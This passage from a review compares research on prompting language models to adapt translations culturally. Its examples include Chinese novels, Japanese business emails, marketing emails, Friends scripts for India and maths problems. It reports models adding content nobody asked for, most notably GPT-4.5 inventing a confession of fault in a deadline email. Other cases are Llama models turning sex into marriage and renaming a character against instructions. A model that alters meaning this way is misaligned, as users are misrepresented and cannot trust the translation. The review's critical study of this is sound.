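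The method is biased because the communicative prompt lets the model reword, and almost any plain translation would be further from a reworded version than from one with little rewording. Still, the result fits the scores, which changed more under the communicative prompt than under the semantic one.

*On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (Wang and Di, 2026) seems to find the opposite. Eight models translated 500 passages from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century Chinese novel, into Japanese. The models, mostly from 2025, included GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The passages covered ecology, religion, material culture, language and society, with 100 for each topic. The researchers classed each translation as domestication, foreignisation, a mixture or something else. More than 80% of each model's translations were purely domestication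 or purely foreignisation, and domestication was clearly more common.

In one passage, a character complains that somebody has become a 香饽饽 (a steaming hot bun), meaning that everyone wants him. All eight models left out the image of the bun. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Japanese idiom for someone in great demand, and others wrote simply that he was popular. Ito Sohei, whose published translation served as the reference, kept the bun and put its meaning in brackets.

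The models did not always behave like this. Another passage has a proverb about a clever wife who cannot make porridge without rice, and six of the eight models kept both the porridge and the rice. DeepSeek-R1 replaced the proverb with a Japanese saying that you cannot wave a sleeve you don't have, and Gemini wrote that you cannot do business without capital.

Both studies can be right because they compare the translations with different things. Yuan and colleagues compare a model's default output with other output from the same model. Suppose a model writes "speak of the devil" under all three prompts. Its default translation will be close to its semantic one, even though neither keeps the reference to Cao Cao. Wang and Di look at what happens to the Chinese image, so they would class the same sentence as domesticated. A similarity score for a whole sentence may also change very little when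 one idiom in it changes.

The Japanese study, too, defines domestication broadly. The category includes substitutes from the target culture, general descriptions, and anything that reproduces the function of the original. Calling the human bun "popular" counts as domestication, although it adds nothing Japanese. In Davies's terms this is globalisation, which removes the source culture from the text without adapting the text to another culture.

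The choice of text probably matters too. Wang and Di selected passages for their cultural content, and a fifth of them are idioms, proverbs and similar expressions, which often make no sense when translated literally. Chinese and Japanese also share written characters and much religious and literary tradition, so Japanese often has an equivalent expression. Ito, for example, translates a Chinese word for the underworld as the court of Enma, the judge of the dead in both traditions. CanMT includes Chinese to Japanese as only one of twelve directions, and the researchers report similarity for each model but not for each direction.

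The two studies may also not have given the models comparable instructions. Wang and Di do not print their translation prompt. If it mentioned Japanese readers or literary style, the output was not a default in the same sense as in the other study. They also do not say who assigned the strategy labels.

They also report that reasoning models domesticated more than the others. This is only suggestive, because most of their comparisons are between different models, and only Qwen3 appears both with and without reasoning. They also list Gemini 2.5 Flash as a non-reasoning model in their main comparison but as a reasoning model in their error analysis. In CanMT, reasoning improved fidelity more than naturalness, which hardly suggests freer translation. Both findings could hold if reasoning reduces misreadings, which raises fidelity, and also gives a model more chances to find a local idiom.

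Even with domestication, the models scored lower than the human translator, Ito. Sixteen native speakers of Chinese or Japanese, eight professors and eight graduate students, gave Ito's version 4.27 out of 5 overall. The models averaged 3.64, and the best, o4-mini, scored 3.89. The gap between the models and Ito was wider on cultural appropriateness, where they averaged 3.62 and he scored 4.28, than on accuracy or fluency.

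The raters disagreed about what makes a translation easy to read. Students gave Ito's version 3.70 for readability, below some of the models, while professors gave it 4.52. Interviews afterwards showed that students judged by how easily they could follow the Japanese, whereas professors wanted a style that suited an old novel. An instruction to produce natural Japanese could refer to either standard.

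### Telling the model who will read the translation

The communicative prompt in CanMT has the same gap. It asks for adaptation but specifies only the readers' language, so a Spanish translation could be for a schoolchild in Lima or a professor in Madrid. The fullest prompt in *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (Lai and Li, 2026) names the readers but does not ask for adaptation.

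They had GPT-5.2 translate four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País* into Chinese, using four prompts:

- The basic prompt was a direct prompt.
- The role prompt called the model an expert in translating news and opinion pieces, and asked for accurate, fluent and stylistically appropriate Chinese.
- The context prompt described the editorial's subject and background.
- The brief combined the role and the context, named the audience as Chinese readers interested in international affairs, and gave the purpose as conveying the author's opinion, stance and arguments accurately.

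The researchers wrote every prompt in Chinese, Spanish and English, which produced 48 translations. Two bilingual annotators with professional translation experience marked the errors separately and then agreed on a single list. Each translation started with 10 points and lost 0.1 for a minor error, 0.3 for a medium one and 0.5 for a major one.

| Prompt | Average score | Awkward style | Unidiomatic style | Mistranslations |
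|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 7.84 | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Role | 8.35 | 29 | 40 | 3 |
| Context | 8.30 | 22 | 41 | 3 |
| Brief | 8.66 | 19 | 40 | 3 |

The last three columns give total errors across the twelve translations made with each prompt. The brief halved the number of awkward constructions and cut major style errors from an average of 2.0 per translation to 0.5. It also scored higher than the basic prompt in every pairing of article and prompt language. But the twelve pairings used only four articles, so they are not independent tests.

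The brief did not reduce unidiomatic phrasing, which was the most common error. This differs from CanMT, where the communicative prompt made translations sound more native. But the brief never asks the model to sound native, and the two studies also differ in model, genre and scoring. There are too few mistranslations to show that richer prompts make a model less accurate. Three mistranslations in each group might even be one mistake repeated in all three prompt languages.

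This experiment shows that a prompt can improve a translation for its readers without telling the model to adapt the content. An editorial on pension reform probably has less to adapt than a novel, and its readers want to know the newspaper's position, so a brief that asks for accuracy suits the task.

The advantage of a brief is not well established across languages and models. An earlier study, *Prompting ChatGPT for Translation* (He, 2024), tested translation briefs and assigned roles. According to Lai and Li, basic prompts did better than briefs in that study, and the role of translator worked best. *How well do Large Language Models handle Machine Translation?* compares simple and detailed prompts for Spanish-to-Czech translations of marketing and literary texts by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The 132 native Czech speakers who rated the translations for naturalness and grammar preferred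 those from the simple prompts. Extra instructions can apparently make a translation worse, though both studies used models older than GPT-5.2.

The language of the prompt made almost no difference to GPT-5.2's Chinese translations. Average scores were 8.33 for prompts in English and Spanish and 8.20 for prompts in Chinese. Bove, Di Cataldo and Maestroni found a larger effect in *Evaluating the Effect of Prompt Language on LLM-based Translation*, which used GPT-5.1 to translate advertising and biomedical texts between Spanish and Italian. Professional translators and other specialists compared pairs of translations made with the same brief, written either in English or in the target language. The version from the target-language prompt was the most popular choice for 25 of the 40 texts, and the version from the English prompt was the most popular for nine. The raters were choosing a starting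 point for editing, so their choices are weak evidence about cultural fit.

### Where a cultural instruction helps

Chen and Zhou (2026) tested an explicit cultural instruction on the translation of tourism texts, where explanation is normal. They had a language model translate 140 Chinese excerpts into English, once with a minimal prompt and once with a prompt that included the instruction. Experts rated how adequately each version conveyed the culture. The instruction helped with factual matters such as customs, cuisine and architecture, but helped much less with poetry, rhetoric and symbols.

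This is plausible, because a model can add a fact about a temple roof in a few words, but there may be no short fact that makes a line of poetry work in English. Other studies find a similar order of difficulty, though they did not vary the prompt by type of item. In CanMT, contextual accuracy averaged 5.03 for geography and ecology and 4.39 for idioms, proverbs, allusions and the like. In one example from the second group, a narrator recalls his father calling him beyond hope since childhood. A model mistranslated this as "I was raised without medicine, my mother said." In the Japanese study, passages about material culture and ecology scored higher than those about language and society.

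Chen and Zhou also noticed that the model rarely elaborated on a cultural reference unless the prompt asked for it. When asked, it elaborated in much the same way throughout, largely regardless of which references needed explaining. A human translator might explain an unfamiliar festival but not the tea. The researchers also compared the output with expert "thick" translations, which explain a great deal. A translation with many explanations looks good by that standard, but the same approach to dialogue in a novel would produce something like the guidebook version of Priya's Holi.

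### Comparing direct, adaptation and self-explanation prompts

Yuan and colleagues came closest to testing all three kinds of prompt on the same texts, in an experiment with explanatory notes that used four of the same models. The experiment's labels are ambiguous, but on the most likely reading, explaining raised the cultural adaptation scores of the two larger models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, by at least 0.16, while the communicative prompt changed them by +0.07 and −0.08 respectively. Contextual accuracy showed a similar difference. On the small Llama-3-8B, both methods lowered the cultural adaptation score, and explaining lowered it more.

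This makes sense if the models' main difficulty was working out what an item meant. Permission to adapt does little to help a model that has misunderstood an idiom. But for the explanation experiment, the researchers report only the two scores for culture-specific items, not fidelity or naturalness. The notes may have led the models to pad their sentences with explanations, which would make the gain less valuable. The communicative prompt also doesn't name an audience, so it is a weak example of an adaptation prompt.

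The studies also measured different things. Yao and colleagues measured how often self-explanation beat a human translation for clarity, Lai and Li counted errors in editorials, and Chen and Zhou collected expert ratings of tourism texts. We cannot convert a gain of 3.5 percentage points in wins, 0.33 points of naturalness and 0.82 points on an error scale into a common unit. The results give some idea of what each instruction tends to change, but not enough to rank the three.

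They also do not show what happens when a prompt combines the two instructions. To find out, researchers would need to give the same models the same passages with each instruction alone and with both together, specify the intended readers, and score both what the translation loses and how well it suits those readers.

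## What native speakers say about culturally prompted translations

The CanMT researchers used GPT-5-nano in place of human readers, but Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) asked 50 native Japanese speakers to rate translations for *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*. They had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025 that newer ones have since replaced, translate five American office emails into Japanese with three different prompts. They also analysed the language of the translations.

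### Five emails to a Japanese supervisor

Native speakers of American English employed at a large technology company wrote the emails as a subordinate writing to a supervisor. In the five emails, the subordinate asks for a deadline extension, declines an after-hours event, objects to an unrealistic timeline, apologises for sending incorrect data, and thanks the supervisor for approving a proposal. Tenzer and colleagues chose these situations because they are socially delicate and American and Japanese offices tend to handle them differently.

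The three prompts were:

- The plain prompt was a direct prompt.
- The audience prompt gave the model the role of a bilingual translator who knows Japanese business etiquette. It said that a US-based subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and asked for natural, polite and respectful Japanese.
- The instructional prompt repeated all this and added a paragraph of rules. Among other things, it told the model to address superiors by surname and job title, use set opening and closing phrases, avoid direct refusals, and convey humility.

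Tenzer and colleagues conclude that users can get much better results by adding "one straightforward line of cultural context". But their audience prompt also assigns a role and asks for politeness, as well as naming the reader. A request for polite Japanese that didn't mention the supervisor might have had much of the same effect.

### What changed in the Japanese

The researchers coded the emails for formality, directness and mitigation, meaning the ways in which a writer softens or strengthens what a message does. They used a scheme by the linguists Juliane House and Dániel Kádár. One Japanese native speaker coded all 15 translations, so there is no measure of how far a second coder would have agreed. These are some of the counts, each a total for five emails:

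| Feature | English originals | Plain prompt | Audience prompt | Instructional prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Statements framed around the writer ("I") | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Intensifiers ("terribly sorry") | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Softeners of all kinds | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| Self-deprecation (one kind of softener) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
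| Attempts to secure agreement in advance | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The clearest change was in names. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the American first names and added a respectful suffix, *-san* or *-sama*. With the audience prompt it switched to surnames, and with the instructional prompt it also used job titles and signed with the writer's full name. With both cultural prompts, it dropped the American habit of thanking people in advance for agreeing.

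Tenzer and colleagues expected the emails to move closer to Japanese norms with each richer prompt. They report that this happened in four of their six categories: forms of address, the framing of who acts, intensifying words, and supporting remarks such as reasons and apologies. But their counts don't show a steady shift in all four. Statements framed around "I" had already disappeared under the plain prompt, because Japanese normally leaves such pronouns out. Intensifying words became more common with the audience prompt, but did not increase further with the extra rules.

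The other two categories were directness and softeners. Requests did not become consistently less direct, although the instructional prompt described Japanese communication as frequently indirect. The coder found only four to six relevant phrases in each set of five emails, too few to reveal anything but a very large shift. The total number of softeners fell with the audience prompt and rose again with the instructional one. The type of softener changed more clearly, from phrases such as "I believe" and "unfortunately" in the English emails towards honorific verb forms and self-deprecation in the Japanese versions.

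### How Japanese readers rated the emails

The 50 raters, whom the researchers recruited through the survey platform Prolific, read all 15 translations in random order. For each one, they rated whether its politeness, directness and formality suited the situation, and whether they would go along with what it said. These are the average ratings on a scale of one to seven:

| Measure | Plain prompt | Audience prompt | Instructional prompt |
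|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |
| Willingness to comply | 5.41 | 5.55 | 5.64 |

Both cultural prompts made the emails significantly more appropriate than the plain prompt did. Only the instructional prompt significantly increased willingness to comply. The two cultural prompts did not differ significantly from each other on either measure.

The statistically significant differences are small in practice. The largest, 0.31 points for appropriateness, is equivalent to about three in ten ratings rising by one point. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.52, so the real benefit could be close to nothing or as much as half a point. The raters also considered the plain translations fairly appropriate. On this evidence, an American who sends a Japanese supervisor the plain version is unlikely to cause much offence, although Tenzer and colleagues warn that models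 given no cultural cues often write text that is too direct, casual or impolite for some contexts.

Willingness to comply is a weaker measure than appropriateness because the participants only imagined receiving the emails, and one email was a thank-you note that contained no request. Half of the participants also finished within 14 minutes, which allows less than a minute to read each email and answer eight questions about it. That is long enough to notice a rude tone, but probably not to think hard about who caused a delay.

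*Prompting for Pragmatics* (2026), an article in *Management International Review* on an experiment with the same design, describes the results as a threshold effect, in which telling the model about the reader makes an email polite enough and further rules add nothing that readers notice. The abstract also says that both cultural prompts significantly outperformed the plain one, but in the 2025 paper the audience prompt's effect on willingness to comply, 0.13 points, was not significant. The evidence for a threshold is weak, because the instructional prompt scored 0.11 points higher than the audience prompt for appropriateness, and 50 raters are too few to tell a real difference of that size from chance.

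### Rules about a whole country

The rules in the instructional prompt describe Japan as "high-context, high power-distance, and collectivist". These terms, from the anthropologist Edward Hall and the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, mean roughly that people leave much unsaid, accept hierarchy and put the group first. The prompt applies them to every Japanese workplace and doesn't mention that the imagined supervisor works for a multinational technology firm, where staff might well use first names.

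The coding is also partly circular, because the rules told the model to use job titles and humble phrases, and the researchers then counted these as signs of cultural sensitivity. The counts show that GPT-4.5 could follow the rules, but not that the rules were right about Japan. The ratings are a better test because they come from Japanese people, and adding the rules to a prompt that already described the reader did little to improve them.

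### "My failure to check properly"

In the English email about the deadline, the writer asks for two more days to finish a report because "the Content Library dashboard is not updated". The colleague who runs the dashboard has promised to update it within 24 hours. The writer apologises for any inconvenience and offers to learn the dashboard's update schedule so future reports can fit around it.

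With the instructional prompt, GPT-4.5 added the phrase 私の確認不足, "my failure to check properly", which the English writer never says. Tenzer and colleagues classify it as self-deprecation, which draws attention to the writer's shortcomings so that the supervisor will accept the request more easily.

The added phrase could be just a courtesy. Japanese speakers often preface a request with phrases like 未熟者ですが, "although I am still inexperienced", and nobody takes them literally. A supervisor might likewise read the added phrase as a sign that the writer knows a late report is a nuisance. Without it, the email might seem to shift all the blame onto a colleague, which the American writer probably didn't intend. The original also comes close to the same idea, since someone who promises to learn the schedule is admitting that they did not know it. A defender of the translation could argue that it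 has the same effect on a Japanese supervisor as the English would have on an American one, which is what Nida wanted from dynamic equivalence.

But the phrase could also be a new admission of fault. "I failed to check" is a specific claim that could be false, while "I am inexperienced" is vague enough to be a formula. The writer blames an outdated dashboard in the English email but accepts part of the blame in the Japanese. A supervisor might remember this at the next performance review, or forward the email to someone who wants to know why the report was late. Tenzer and colleagues point out that Japanese writers usually omit pronouns except in apologies, where referring to oneself explicitly signals full responsibility. The added phrase begins with 私の ("my"), which is another reason to take it literally.

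The second reading seems safer for a translator to act on, because the email could have been just as humble without the invented fault. One of the other translations opens its objection with お手数をおかけいたしますが, roughly "I am sorry to trouble you, but", a conventional apology that includes no claim about who did what. Nobody asked GPT-4.5 to make up a mistake, but the instructional prompt called for humility and for language that protects the dignity of both writer and reader, and confessing to a small failure is one way to follow those instructions.

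The raters never saw the English originals, so the study measures cultural fit but provides no evidence from readers about faithfulness. Raters could judge whether an email sounded right coming from a subordinate, but not whether it matched what the subordinate had written. A polite email about the wrong report could have scored just as well. The researchers could have learned more about this phrase by asking the Japanese raters who was responsible for the delay, then asking Americans who had read the original the same question.

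An American who reads no Japanese is even less able to notice the problem. Tenzer and colleagues suggest adding a "culture-aware" setting to translation tools, which would let users make such changes with a click. In *AI in multilingual organizational communication* (2026), Glikson, Asscher and Harush asked people to imagine a job that came with translation software. Participants felt more confident about leading in a global company if the software adapted messages to other cultures. The experiments assumed good translations, but in a real office the same confidence could lead a manager to send a confession without knowing it.

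### Native speakers who saw both texts

Raters can judge faithfulness only if they can see the source. In *Be My Cheese?*, a much larger comparison, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) gave native speakers five English marketing emails along with their translations. The study covered seven models and 15 combinations of language and place, including Swahili in Kenya, Spanish in Mexico and Cantonese in Hong Kong. Five people from each place rated every model's translations.

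All five researchers work for Appen, a company that sells data and human evaluation to AI developers, and they recruited the raters through Appen's platform. Appen benefits if customers believe that machine translations need human checking, and it recommended such checking after a smaller study in 2025, according to the trade magazine MultiLingual. But the researchers have published the translations, ratings and instructions, so others can check their conclusions.

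Every translation used the same prompt, "Translate the following email for use in [language] in [country/region]." The prompt names a place but does not ask for adaptation, and without a second prompt for comparison, the results cannot show what a cultural instruction changes. The same people sometimes rated fit and faithfulness quite differently on the scale of 0 to 3.

| Model | Suits the audience | Keeps the content | Overall quality |
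|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.38 | 2.23 | 2.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.25 | 2.10 | 1.97 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 2.19 | 1.92 | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.05 | 1.77 | 1.72 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 1.94 | 1.72 | 1.60 |
| Llama 4 | 1.81 | 1.59 | 1.47 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 1.55 | 1.21 | 1.09 |

Every model did better at suiting the audience than at keeping the content. The gap was widest for Aya Expanse 8B, the weakest model, and narrowest for the two strongest. The cause is more likely to be ordinary mistranslation than excessive adaptation, which one might expect to be more common in the more capable models.

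The two scores also overlap more than they appear to. The researchers asked raters to imagine receiving the email as customers, and defined the scale by how a customer would react. The lowest rating was for failures that would leave a customer disappointed, confused or offended. Raters used the same scale for content, so a translation could change a detail and still score well for content if no customer would mind.

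The raters also scored 25 short passages from the emails. Holidays averaged 2.20 and general cultural concepts 2.19, compared with 1.65 for idioms and 1.45 for puns. A cheese shop's Valentine's Day line, "Will you brie mine?", often came out as "be my cheese", which loses both the pun and the romance. The cultural concepts include "Happy Birthday" and "Zoom call", which are easy to translate, so their high average is not very informative.

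The score for holidays may also be too high. One email advertises swimwear for Labor Day, which falls in early September in the US, at the end of summer. A literal Portuguese translation of the name would be correct, but the advertisement would make no sense in Brazil, where the holiday falls on 1 May, in autumn. A translator would have to choose another occasion or explain the American one, and a rater would have to decide whether that choice counted for or against the translation.

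Raters often disagreed, partly because people who share a language differ in what they find funny. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, their agreement on the short passages was 0.45 overall and 0.31 for puns. With only five raters for each place, the results are better evidence of broad differences between models than of what readers in, say, Kenya want.

Van Doren and Holland (2025), also titled *Be My Cheese?*, has an example in which cultural fit conflicts with faithfulness. One model translated "Singles Day", a shopping festival that began in China, into Korean as "Pepero Day", when Koreans give each other chocolate-covered biscuit sticks. Van Doren and Holland praise this as good localisation. The substitution works in an advertisement because both days fall on 11 November, so a discount would still apply on the right date. In a news report about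 Chinese retail sales, it would be an error.

### Scoring meaning and fit separately

Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, went further in separating the two judgments. They showed native speakers the English sentence, its translation, and an instruction describing the intended audience, tone and purpose. Each rater gave one score out of 100 for how well the translation kept the meaning and another, called adaptedness, for how well it suited the instruction. There was one rater each for French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese, and each rated 160 translations.

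The two scores were strongly correlated (0.86), as one would expect when some translations are simply bad. But they differed by more than 20 points for 12% of the translations, and for 21% of those from conversations. One Khmer translation got 100 for meaning and 50 for adaptedness, with the comment "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh", a difference that a single score would have hidden. The other reported examples also keep the meaning but get the tone wrong. The Japanese deadline email may have the opposite problem, which raters can only catch if they have the source and look for additions.

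Merx and colleagues used a model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, to compare translations made with and without instructions. They tested open models from Google's Gemma family and repeated the main tests with a Qwen model. For the Gemma models with at least 12 billion parameters, instructions raised adaptedness by an average of 10.2 points and the score for meaning by 2.6. This need not conflict with the lower fidelity under CanMT's communicative prompt, since that score penalised paraphrase. With instructions, nearly half of the smallest Gemma model's translations into Javanese failed completely, mostly because it wrote in another language such as Indonesian.

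The gains depended heavily on the type of text. Instructions raised adaptedness by 16.5 points for conversations but only 2.5 for how-to guides. In a separate test on French news, both scores fell slightly. This fits the idea that models write fairly formally unless told otherwise, which suits a news report but not a chat between friends.

Merx and colleagues also found that most of the benefit came from describing the situation, for example by saying that two friends are talking, and less from explicit instructions such as "use an informal tone". In a further test on choosing formal or informal language, models given a description of the situation were 96% as accurate as models given a direct label. The models had learned some local conventions on their own, such as addressing strangers online informally in German but formally in Japanese. This is consistent with the small difference between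 the two cultural prompts in the email study, and suggests that users can often say who is writing to whom and leave out the theory of national character.

Even an instruction about the situation can lead the model to add something to the text. For the test sentence "I am glad that you agree", the instruction describes a sarcastic message between two female friends. Without the instruction, the model wrote a stiff French sentence with the formal *vous*. With it, the model wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement." The informal *tu* is clearly right, and the sarcasm comes through. But *finalement* means "in the end", which implies that the friend took some persuading. That isn't in the English sentence, and the model had not seen the rest of the conversation.

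## What changes when models rewrite text for another country

The extra *finalement* and the Japanese writer's invented oversight were side effects of instructions about tone and situation. In 2024, Singh and colleagues asked for much larger changes. They had three models rewrite dialogues from *Friends* for an Indian audience but keep them in English. Because the language stays the same, readers can easily see what the adaptation changed.

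### *Friends* for an Indian audience

The scripts contained 1,110 conversations, in which the Indian annotators had marked 3,192 occurrences of items that might need adapting. The prompt told the models to:

- replace references, humour and slang that would be foreign to Indians
- adapt offensive content and "socially sensitive or taboo content"
- keep the original intent, and keep the jokes as funny as they were
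- leave character names alone, and add or delete no lines
- write only in English, without mixing in words from another language

It also included two worked examples, in which a Thanksgiving present became a Diwali present and gelato became kulfi.

The models were Llama-2 70B, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3 8B, which Meta released in 2023 and 2024. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. To measure how much each model had changed the scripts, the researchers counted how many of the marked items were missing from the new versions. Another model, Mixtral, then scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and its scores correlated with those of human raters on a sample of 100.

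| Measure | Llama-2 70B | Llama-3 70B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked items changed | 45% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Localisation | 3.53 | 4.44 | 4.36 |
| Content preservation | 4.56 | 4.27 | 4.03 |
| Naturalness | 4.32 | 4.05 | 3.97 |
| Stereotyping (lower is better) | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.62 |

Llama-2 70B changed the fewest items, preserved the most content and stereotyped least. Llama-3 8B changed the most items and did worst on both preservation and stereotyping. These results are partly due to how much each model changed. A model that returned the script untouched would score perfectly on preservation and add no stereotypes about India, but it would not have adapted anything.

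Three models are also too few to establish a general trade-off. If preservation were unrelated to the number of changes, three models would still rank in this order by chance one time in six. These three differ in size and training, either of which could explain the scores.

Results from the two Llama-3 models suggest that a better model can avoid some of the damage. The larger model changed slightly fewer items than the smaller but scored better for localisation, preservation and stereotyping. In Llama-2 70B's scripts, the more localised conversations tended to be less natural and more stereotyped, whereas in Llama-3 70B's scripts, localisation and naturalness were unrelated. A more direct test would prompt one model for different amounts of adaptation.

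Llama-3 8B also changed a lot of text that nobody had marked. It made 12,177 edits, nearly four times the number of marked items and more than twice as many as the larger Llama-3 model made. Renamed characters may account for some of these edits. In one published example, it changed Monica Geller to Nalini Goyal despite an instruction in the prompt to leave names unchanged.

### From sex to marriage

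In that example, Monica's friend Franny comes back from Florida and guesses, "You had sex, didn't you?" Llama-2 70B kept the line. Llama-3 70B changed it to "You had a romantic getaway, didn't you?" and Llama-3 8B to "You got married, didn't you?"

All three models also changed Franny's trip from Florida to Goa, which does little harm because the scene only needs a holiday destination. Replacing sex with marriage, though, changes what happened, and a viewer would now expect Monica to have a husband in the next scene.

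Another edit replaced "sexually" with "romantically". Mixtral, which also sorted the edits by Davies's strategies, classed this as globalisation, the use of a more general term. It gave the same label to an edit that changed "predicament room" to "waiting lounge". But "romantically" is not more general than "sexually", since people can be involved in either way without the other, and a comedy about dating gets much of its material from the difference. Indian viewers would have understood the original word, but the edit removes it because they might disapprove. This is censorship, which Davies's list doesn't include.

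The models did this after a prompt asked them to adapt taboo content. One of the prompt's worked examples turned "Hope I score tonight!" into "Hope it goes well!" and a kiss at the start of a date into a handshake. The same prompt told the models to keep the original intent, so in a scene about sex they could not follow both instructions. A broadcaster might want such cuts for a family channel, but a user who asks a model to respect a country's sensitivities would probably not expect it to turn an unmarried character into a married one.

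A prompt can also forbid this kind of change. In *CultureGuard* (2025), researchers adapted English examples to train safety filters in other languages. Such filters must learn to recognise harmful text, so a cleaned-up example would be useless. The researchers told a model to change names, foods, festivals and idioms without applying any ethical filter of its own. They then had each text's safety reassessed and kept only the texts whose label had not changed.

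Many of the failures in adapting *Friends* had nothing to do with prudery. In one scene, a divorced man suggests breaking something valuable that belongs to an ex, "say her–", and Monica offers "leg?" Llama-2 70B changed this to "Bindi?", the mark that many Indian women wear on the forehead. The change was unnecessary because Indian viewers would understand "leg", and it made no sense because a bindi can't be broken.

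In another scene, Chandler would rather be Mr. Peanut than Mr. Salty, and Joey objects that Mr. Salty is a sailor and so must be the toughest snack there is. Llama-3 70B replaced the mascots with the Indian snack companies Haldiram's and Bikano, and Joey now argues that Bikano is "a strong brand". The new names are as familiar in India as the old ones are in America, but the joke no longer works because it depended on Mr. Salty being a sailor.

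The same model changed a line in which Joey wishes everyone a happy Chanukah because his only candles were left behind by a Jewish roommate. In the new version, the roommate was Hindu, the candles are *diyas* (oil lamps) and the festival is Diwali. This loses the oddity of the original, because most Indians are Hindu and diyas in a flat need no explanation.

Some substitutions work. Llama-3 8B changed Chandler's "Dehydrated Japanese noodles under fluorescent lights" to "Maggi under the streetlights", which names a popular brand of instant noodles and keeps his mock-romantic tone. Singh and colleagues suggest that human adapters use such scripts as a starting point, which seems right for a comedy.

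### Sixty maths problems in seven languages

A maths problem should be easier to adapt than a sitcom, because the story only has to be plausible and the numbers have to stay the same. For their audit *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) had Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro adapt 60 English problems from GSM8K, a collection of American primary-school maths problems, in mid-2025. These models were much stronger than the Llamas, though newer versions have since replaced them too.

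The model was told that it was an elementary school maths teacher in a named country and was asked for a translation that "fits the cultural context of students" there. The prompt did not specify what to change. The languages were Hindi, Bengali and Punjabi for pupils in India, Urdu and Sindhi for Pakistan, and Italian and Sicilian for Italy. This produced 1,260 translations.

In one problem, the tooth fairy gives Sharon $5 for her first lost tooth and smaller sums for the next five. In Claude's Sicilian version the girl is called Carmela and the money is in euros, but the fairy remains. Suchdev and Lovato listed 309 such details in the English problems and followed each of them through seven languages and three models, which gave them 6,489 cases. GPT-4.1 proposed the matching words in each translation. An annotator then checked the matches and gave each case one of five labels:

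- preserved: the detail is the same
- localised: a local detail of the same type replaces it
- generalised: a vaguer term replaces it
- type changed: something of a different type replaces it
- missing: the detail has gone

Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini all made the same type of change in 62.5% of cases, but they also chose the same wording in only 33.5%. In an Italian version of a problem about Sarah, for example, all three might replace the name, but one might choose Giulia, another Sofia and the third Chiara. Claude localised the most, GPT-4.1 preserved the most, and Gemini changed the type of detail most often.

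Suchdev and Lovato rightly conclude that choosing a model is a cultural decision, since the model determines which names, foods and places pupils meet. As they acknowledge, it is harmless for models to disagree over whether to use the name Giulia or Sofia. It would matter more if one model routinely chose names from a single religion or region, and agreement rates cannot show whether that happens.

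The models treated different kinds of detail very differently. These are some of the results for all languages and models together:

| Type of detail | Cases | Preserved | Localised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's names | 1,176 | 4.1% | 95.7% |
| Names of currencies | 105 | 0% | 94.3% |
| Food items | 126 | 7.9% | 86.5% |
| Clothing | 168 | 33.3% | 58.3% |
| Units of measurement | 336 | 44.6% | 38.4% |
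| Occupations | 210 | 52.4% | 29.5% |
| Baked goods | 189 | 5.8% | 19.0% |
| Currency signs | 651 | 0.5% | 29.2% |

At the high end, the models preserved 99% of roles such as "student" and 93% of milestones such as a wedding or university admission.

Suchdev and Lovato rank the types by subtracting the preserved share from the localised share, for a score from −1 to +1. They describe types that score near zero as a contested middle where neither choice dominates. That description fits units of measurement, but not currency signs, which the models almost never preserved. When "$5" became "5 euro", the annotators recorded a change of type because a word had replaced a sign, a difference a reader would hardly notice.

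Currency signs make up a tenth of the cases, so this rule also affects the headline figures. If one model wrote "€" and another wrote "euro", they would count as making different types of change. The 62.5% therefore probably understates how similarly the models treated the content of the problems.

The mix of changes depended mainly on the country. Urdu and Sindhi had the most similar mixes of any two languages, and the mixes for the three Indian languages were more like one another than like those for Italian or Sicilian. But the models rarely changed more than surface details of school culture. They changed the children's names and lunches but still called the children "third-graders", an American term for pupils who would be in Class 3 in Pakistan or Standard 3 in India.

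### How adaptation narrows the choice of names

A teacher would have no reason to object to one problem about Carmela, but a worksheet that uses her name in every other problem is too repetitive. This fault can't be seen in any single translation, so Suchdev and Lovato looked for it by comparing the variety of details in the English problems with the variety in each set of translations.

They used Shannon entropy, a measure of variety from information theory. If a name accounts for a share *p* of all the cases, the entropy of the whole set is

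H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where Σ means adding up the results for all the different names. The answer is in bits. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which name is in a problem picked at random.

Suppose eight English problems are about eight different children. Each name has a share of 1/8, and log₂(1/8) is −3, so the entropy is

8 × (1/8 × 3) = 3 bits

Three questions, each of which rules out half of the remaining names, will always find the right one. Now suppose that a model adapts the problems for Pakistan and calls four of the children Ali, two Fatima, one Hamza and one Sana. The entropy falls to

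(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits

Asking "Is it Ali?" now settles half of the cases. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common names that would provide the same variety. This number is 8 for the English problems and about 3.4 for the Pakistani ones. The Pakistani problems use four names, but the number is slightly lower because Ali is so common.

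Suchdev and Lovato calculated the change in entropy for each of 26 categories, such as personal names, food and clothing, and then took the average. It fell for all 21 combinations of language and model. These are the average changes in bits:

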